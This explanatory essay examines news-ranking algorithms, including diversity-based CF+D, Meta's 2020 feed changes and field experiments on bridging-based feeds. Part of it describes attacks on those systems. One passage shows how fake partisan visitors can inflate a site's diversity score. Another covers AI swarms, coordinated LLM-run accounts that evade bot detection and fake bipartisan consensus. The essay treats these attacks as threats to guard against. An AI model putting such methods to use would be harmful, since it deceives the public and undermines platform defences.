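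The researchers also tested for partisan unfairness. They took sites that NewsGuard considers trustworthy and calculated how often CF+D dropped one from the top k when CF had included it. The rates for left-leaning and right-leaning sites differed a little, especially in short lists, but neither side's rate was consistently higher. This suggests that CF+D treats the better outlets on each side about equally, if NewsGuard identifies them correctly. The test doesn't cover good sources whose audiences are one-sided for reasons unrelated to reliability, such as a careful local paper in a county where nearly everyone votes the same way.

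### Fake audiences

Bhadani and colleagues argue that diversity is harder to manipulate than popularity because it depends on who the visitors are rather than how much they click. They add that the platform must be able to detect fake partisan accounts. Without that detection, the advantage mostly disappears. A site with 100 real visitors, all strong Republicans, has a variance of 0. Adding 16 fake strong Democrats would raise it to about 4.3, just above the average, and adding 25 would raise it to 5.8, for a bonus of 0.82. An attacker could also push a rival site down the ranking by sending it many fake visitors with the same affiliation.

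The researchers acknowledged both attacks. They replied that there is a large literature on defending recommender systems and that platforms already collect many signals for catching coordinated fakes. They also cited bot-detection work by Menczer's own group.

That reply is less convincing now. In an article reprinted by Stuff (2026), Menczer describes a network of more than a thousand bots that his group found on Twitter in mid-2023. The bots posted text written by ChatGPT, and the group identified them only because their makers had carelessly let some of ChatGPT's refusal messages through. Botometer, the group's own detection tool, couldn't distinguish such accounts from people.

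Menczer also co-authored a 2026 *Science* article on *AI swarms*, groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and pursue a common goal while varying what they write. In the preprint, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that swarms could plant the same story in opposed communities and create "a mirage of bipartisan grassroot consensus". Swarms can also evade detectors, which usually look for accounts that behave too much alike. Such swarms are close to the worst case for CF+D, because it rewards agreement across party lines.

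Menczer's group has found a related weakness in Community Notes, the system in which X users write and rate corrections to posts. X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, the filter that should have removed those raters stopped working and no helpful notes got through. The 12% threshold is specific to that algorithm and those simulated ratings, so it can't be applied to CF+D, but the result shows that a cross-party signal can fail abruptly when a minority of raters is dishonest.

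Detection of AI campaigns may improve. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) recovered simulated campaigns by combining evidence across messages, users and time. Methods that judge one message at a time miss this coordination. But his approach starts from the text of posts, so it can't analyze accounts that only visit sites or like posts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest requiring stronger proof that accounts belong to real people, but they warn that many people lack identity documents, dissidents need anonymity and attackers can hijack verified accounts.

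The 2022 paper briefly mentions a more promising idea. A platform could measure diversity only among a trusted panel of real people, like those that market researchers recruit, and ignore everyone else's visits. Bots would then have to get into the panel to have any effect. However, a panel would cover a limited number of sites. The study had thousands of participants, but its regressions required at least 30 visitors per site and so included only 1,020 of the 3,765 sites that NewsGuard had scored. New and obscure sites, which platforms know least about, would be the most likely to have too few visitors.

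## Menczer's case for changing platform ranking, and the field evidence

Menczer turned his research into advice for platforms in his 2021 article for The Conversation, which also ran as Nieman Lab's *How “engagement” makes you vulnerable to manipulation and misinformation on social media* (2021). His argument has four premises:

1. When few people have seen an item, its engagement is a noisy signal of its quality.
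2. Ranking by engagement amplifies the noise.
3. Online crowds are neither diverse nor independent, because people gather with others like themselves, unfriend those they disagree with and influence one another.
4. People can fake popularity with trolls, bots and networks of false accounts.

The first two premises come from the 2018 model, and the Fakey experiment gives some support to the third. In a later version of the article, *Facebook’s algorithms fueled foreign propaganda campaigns in 2020*, Menczer adds a case of manipulation from an internal Facebook report. Troll farms in Eastern Europe reached 140 million Americans each month before the 2020 election. Three quarters of those people followed none of the farms' pages and saw the posts only because Facebook's algorithm recommended them. The farms copied posts that already had high engagement, which works even if every like is genuine.

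These premises explain why engagement may fail to identify good content, but not why it would favour bad content, since early luck helps a careful report as often as a hoax. For ranking to favour unreliable news, people must engage with it more than with reliable news, or manipulators must promote it more. The 2021 article contains little about whether people engage more with unreliable news.

Menczer proposed that platforms rely less on engagement when they rank content and that they add *friction*, meaning obstacles that slow the spread of information. For example, a CAPTCHA test or a fee could discourage accounts from liking and sharing at high speed. He expected this to make manipulation harder and to give people less to look at, so they could pay more attention to what they saw. He didn't say what should replace engagement, but CF+D, which his group published the following year, is one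 candidate.

### His position in 2026

Menczer's recent public statements are mostly about AI bots. In *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* (2026), which Stuff reprinted, Menczer writes that there is no single fix and that a first step would be regulation giving researchers access to platform data. He wants platforms to detect coordinated accounts by their timing, movements through the network and the direction of their stories. He also criticises platforms for relaxing moderation and paying people for engaging content. According to CASA's *AI swarms could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy*, he and his co-authors on the *Science* article about AI swarms propose limiting the money people can make from inauthentic engagement.

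Menczer does not withdraw his 2021 argument here, but his emphasis has moved from the ranking formula to manipulation and data access. One of his original proposals, adding friction to rapid liking and sharing, is also less useful now. It would catch crude bots, but AI swarms that pass for people don't need to like and share rapidly.

Caitlin Watkins, executive director of Menczer's observatory, writes in OSoMe's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) that researchers face increasing barriers to the data they need. Menczer had already been involved in a dispute about what can go wrong when outsiders don't know what a platform is doing.

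### The dispute over Facebook's 2020 feed

In 2023, Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* on an experiment with Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election. It covered 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the policy school at Guess's university. Some got a reverse-chronological feed and the rest kept the algorithmic one. Those with the chronological feed spent less time on the site, but their political attitudes hardly changed. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. On their face, these results count against critics of ranking algorithms.

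Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the control group's algorithmic feed changed partway through the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election on 3 November, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its news feed, designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

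To estimate how much this mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on how often Facebook users viewed links to more than a thousand news sources. They counted a source as untrustworthy if Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets, gave it a mixed or low grade for factual reporting. From election day until early March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. The results were similar when they used NewsGuard's scores.

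Meta answered that it had been open with the researchers about its actions at the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The company and its research partners also said that Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions. These replies address the suspicion of interference, but the critics' main point was about the contents of the control feed. Guess and colleagues had partly answered that point in the original paper by acknowledging that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues thought this was insufficient because the system had changed during the experiment.

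*Science* published the critique alongside an editorial by Thorp and Vinson (2024), *Context matters in social media*. Holden Thorp, the journal's editor in chief, told the Wall Street Journal that the paper needed no correction, but that people citing it before the 2024 election should know about the concerns. The later *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* adds the complaint that none of the original papers from the collaboration explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. That is compatible with Meta's answer, since Meta could have told its research partners about the changes without the papers mentioning them.

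A rough calculation, which neither side makes, suggests that the critique shrinks the original finding rather than reversing it. If the chronological feed contained 100 units of untrustworthy content, the algorithmic feed contained about 59. Had the emergency changes cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 units. Had they mattered only from election day, which leaves 51 of the experiment's 91 days, it would have shown about 68. The ordinary algorithm would therefore still have shown roughly 22% to 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. These figures are only indicative, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

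It also helps Menczer's case. If Meta could cut the untrustworthy share by about a quarter within weeks, ranking strongly affects what people see, and a platform can use it to improve what they see. University College Dublin quotes Przemyslaw Grabowicz, the critique's senior author, praising Facebook for the stricter feed. Bagchi and colleagues suggest keeping such a feed outside election periods too. They cite reporting that some Facebook employees believed the company dropped the safeguards for growth.

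The same episode supports the case for disclosure. Guess and colleagues had registered their study design in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes were made or what effect they had. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company under study could change its algorithm to look better. They want platforms to announce major changes, and they want laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act to give outside researchers the means to check.

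The comparison with a chronological feed now matters for policy as well. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Australia's government is moving to make such feeds the default. Menczer proposed in 2021 that ranking depend less on engagement, whereas a chronological feed drops ranking altogether and gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

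### Experiments that changed the ranking

The 24% drop comes from a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed around the election. For instance, more people may have read mainstream coverage of the count. Randomised experiments give cleaner evidence that position matters.

Researchers working with the search engine DuckDuckGo ran a field experiment on more than 463,000 pages of search results about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each with a link to a Russian state-affiliated outlet that had a record of publishing falsehoods. Moving those links down by about eight places cut their click rate from 5.84% to 2.90%. Panels of factual information and a box of related news stories had no statistically significant effect on those clicks. Demotion required someone to decide first which sites to move down.

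Brady and colleagues (2026) tested engagement ranking on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern IPR's *A Detox for Social Media*, they assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of three feeds for two months around the 2024 US election. One ranked posts by engagement, one reduced the influence of extreme and very active users, and one was reverse-chronological. Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. These figures measure the tone and subject of posts, which may have little to do with their reliability.

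An experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues did look at accuracy. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, a personalised engagement-based ranking led participants to more polarised and less accurate beliefs, while other rankings did better.

### Are users the cause?

The best evidence for the view that algorithms only pass on what people like comes from Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*. They collected nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn, mostly from January 2024. They scored the sites by combining ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They compared each user's posts with that user's other posts, so a large following or a talent for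 catchy phrases couldn't explain the result.

On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality sites drew more likes and reshares than the same user's links to higher-quality sites. With the platforms combined, links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more engagement than links to the highest-quality sites. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order.

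This weakens the causal claim against algorithms, because the pattern can arise without them. Switching a platform to a chronological feed probably wouldn't make it disappear. Observational data can't settle whether algorithms make the pattern worse. On X, the only platform with view counts, the tilt towards low-quality links was only a fifth as large for views as for engagement. That gives no sign that X's algorithm was magnifying its users' preferences, although the shape of the follower network could also explain the difference.

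Ranking on other platforms also affects what people post on Mastodon. Clementson argues that people learn from ranked feeds which kinds of messages spread, and gradually change what they produce. A publisher that has learned to write headlines for Facebook or X doesn't write separate ones for Mastodon. Some of what looks like users' own preference may therefore be a response to material that algorithms helped to shape.

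This evidence strengthens the claim that engagement is a poor signal of quality, because the claim doesn't depend on why people engage. If the same person's worse links get more likes, which is the premise Menczer's 2021 argument lacked, a platform that ranks by likes will tend to put those links first.

The tilt is weak, though. In the statistical model, a site one standard deviation higher in quality drew only about 0.01 standard deviations less engagement. This fits the near-zero correlation between popularity and reliability in the 2022 audience study, and it suggests that engagement carries almost no information about reliability, rather than being a strong sign of low reliability. Mosleh and colleagues also found that the gap came more from weak engagement with big newspapers such as the *New York Times* than from strong engagement with the worst sites. High-quality news still drew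 far more engagement in total because people posted much more of it. The data don't cover Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

If engagement is a poor signal, platforms need a better one. *Bridging-based ranking*, which favours content valued by people on different sides of a divide, is a leading candidate. CF+D is closely related, since it rewards sources that both sides visit.

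Researchers usually need a platform's cooperation to test such ideas on it, and platforms rarely cooperate, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) explains. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 American users to a control group or one of five rankings for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no effect on polarisation from a chronological feed or from reducing reshared posts, which is a form of friction.

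Across all five rankings, *affective polarisation* (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other) fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, though that change alone was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. News knowledge didn't change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

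The table gives the separate results, with polarisation and knowledge in standard deviations and time in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation | News knowledge | Facebook time | Reddit time | X time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging (raises constructive posts) | −0.015 | +0.041 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (also lowers hostile posts) | −0.042* | −0.028 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
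| Challenging Stereotypes (adds politically surprising posts) | −0.020 | −0.019 | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval (adds posts predicted to appeal to both parties) | −0.011 | −0.019 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News (adds reliable news) | −0.044* | −0.089 | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |

In Stray and colleagues' headline figures, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. They present these as averages over all five rankings, but the numbers are almost identical to their combined result for the two Uprank rankings alone. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives −0.29 for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. The signs are the same, but the increase on X looks much smaller.

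Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to CF+D, and its results were disappointing. It had no detectable effect on polarisation, and it cut time on X by half a minute from an average of about three minutes. But it doesn't test CF+D, because nobody measured who liked the posts. Instead, GPT-4o-mini, a language model, scored each post from 1 to 5 on how far an average Republican and an average Democrat would find it "valuable, interesting, and engaging". A post qualified if it scored at least 3 for both.

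Unlike a measured audience, a prediction works for a post that nobody has seen yet, and fake visitors can't alter it. But it can be wrong about what Republicans or Democrats actually like, and Stray and colleagues did not systematically validate the scores. Bhadani and colleagues showed that sources with mixed audiences are more reliable, but nobody has shown the same for posts that a language model expects both parties to enjoy.

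Add News inserted posts from 95 outlets that both NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, another rating service, consider highly reliable, with half the weight on moderate outlets and a quarter each on left-leaning and right-leaning ones. It matched the posts to topics each user had seen before and limited them to 15% of the day's feed. It reduced polarisation the most of the five, but people learned no more about the news, and their experience of the platforms got worse.

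The lack of learning may reflect how little added news users saw more than a flaw in the idea. They averaged only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in their desktop browsers, so the added news probably filled little more than one of those minutes. The extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones. The knowledge test also asked people to judge whether just five recent headlines were true, and they could have learned the answers elsewhere.

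Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because less polarised users would share less polarising posts and creators would adapt to the new incentives. Small or null results also call for caution more generally because, according to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), randomised trials rest on assumptions that easily fail on social media, especially for effects on society as a whole. But trials could also miss harmful effects. If a platform adopted Diverse Approval, creators would soon learn which phrasings GPT-4o-mini scores highly for both parties, and accurate reporting might not score well.
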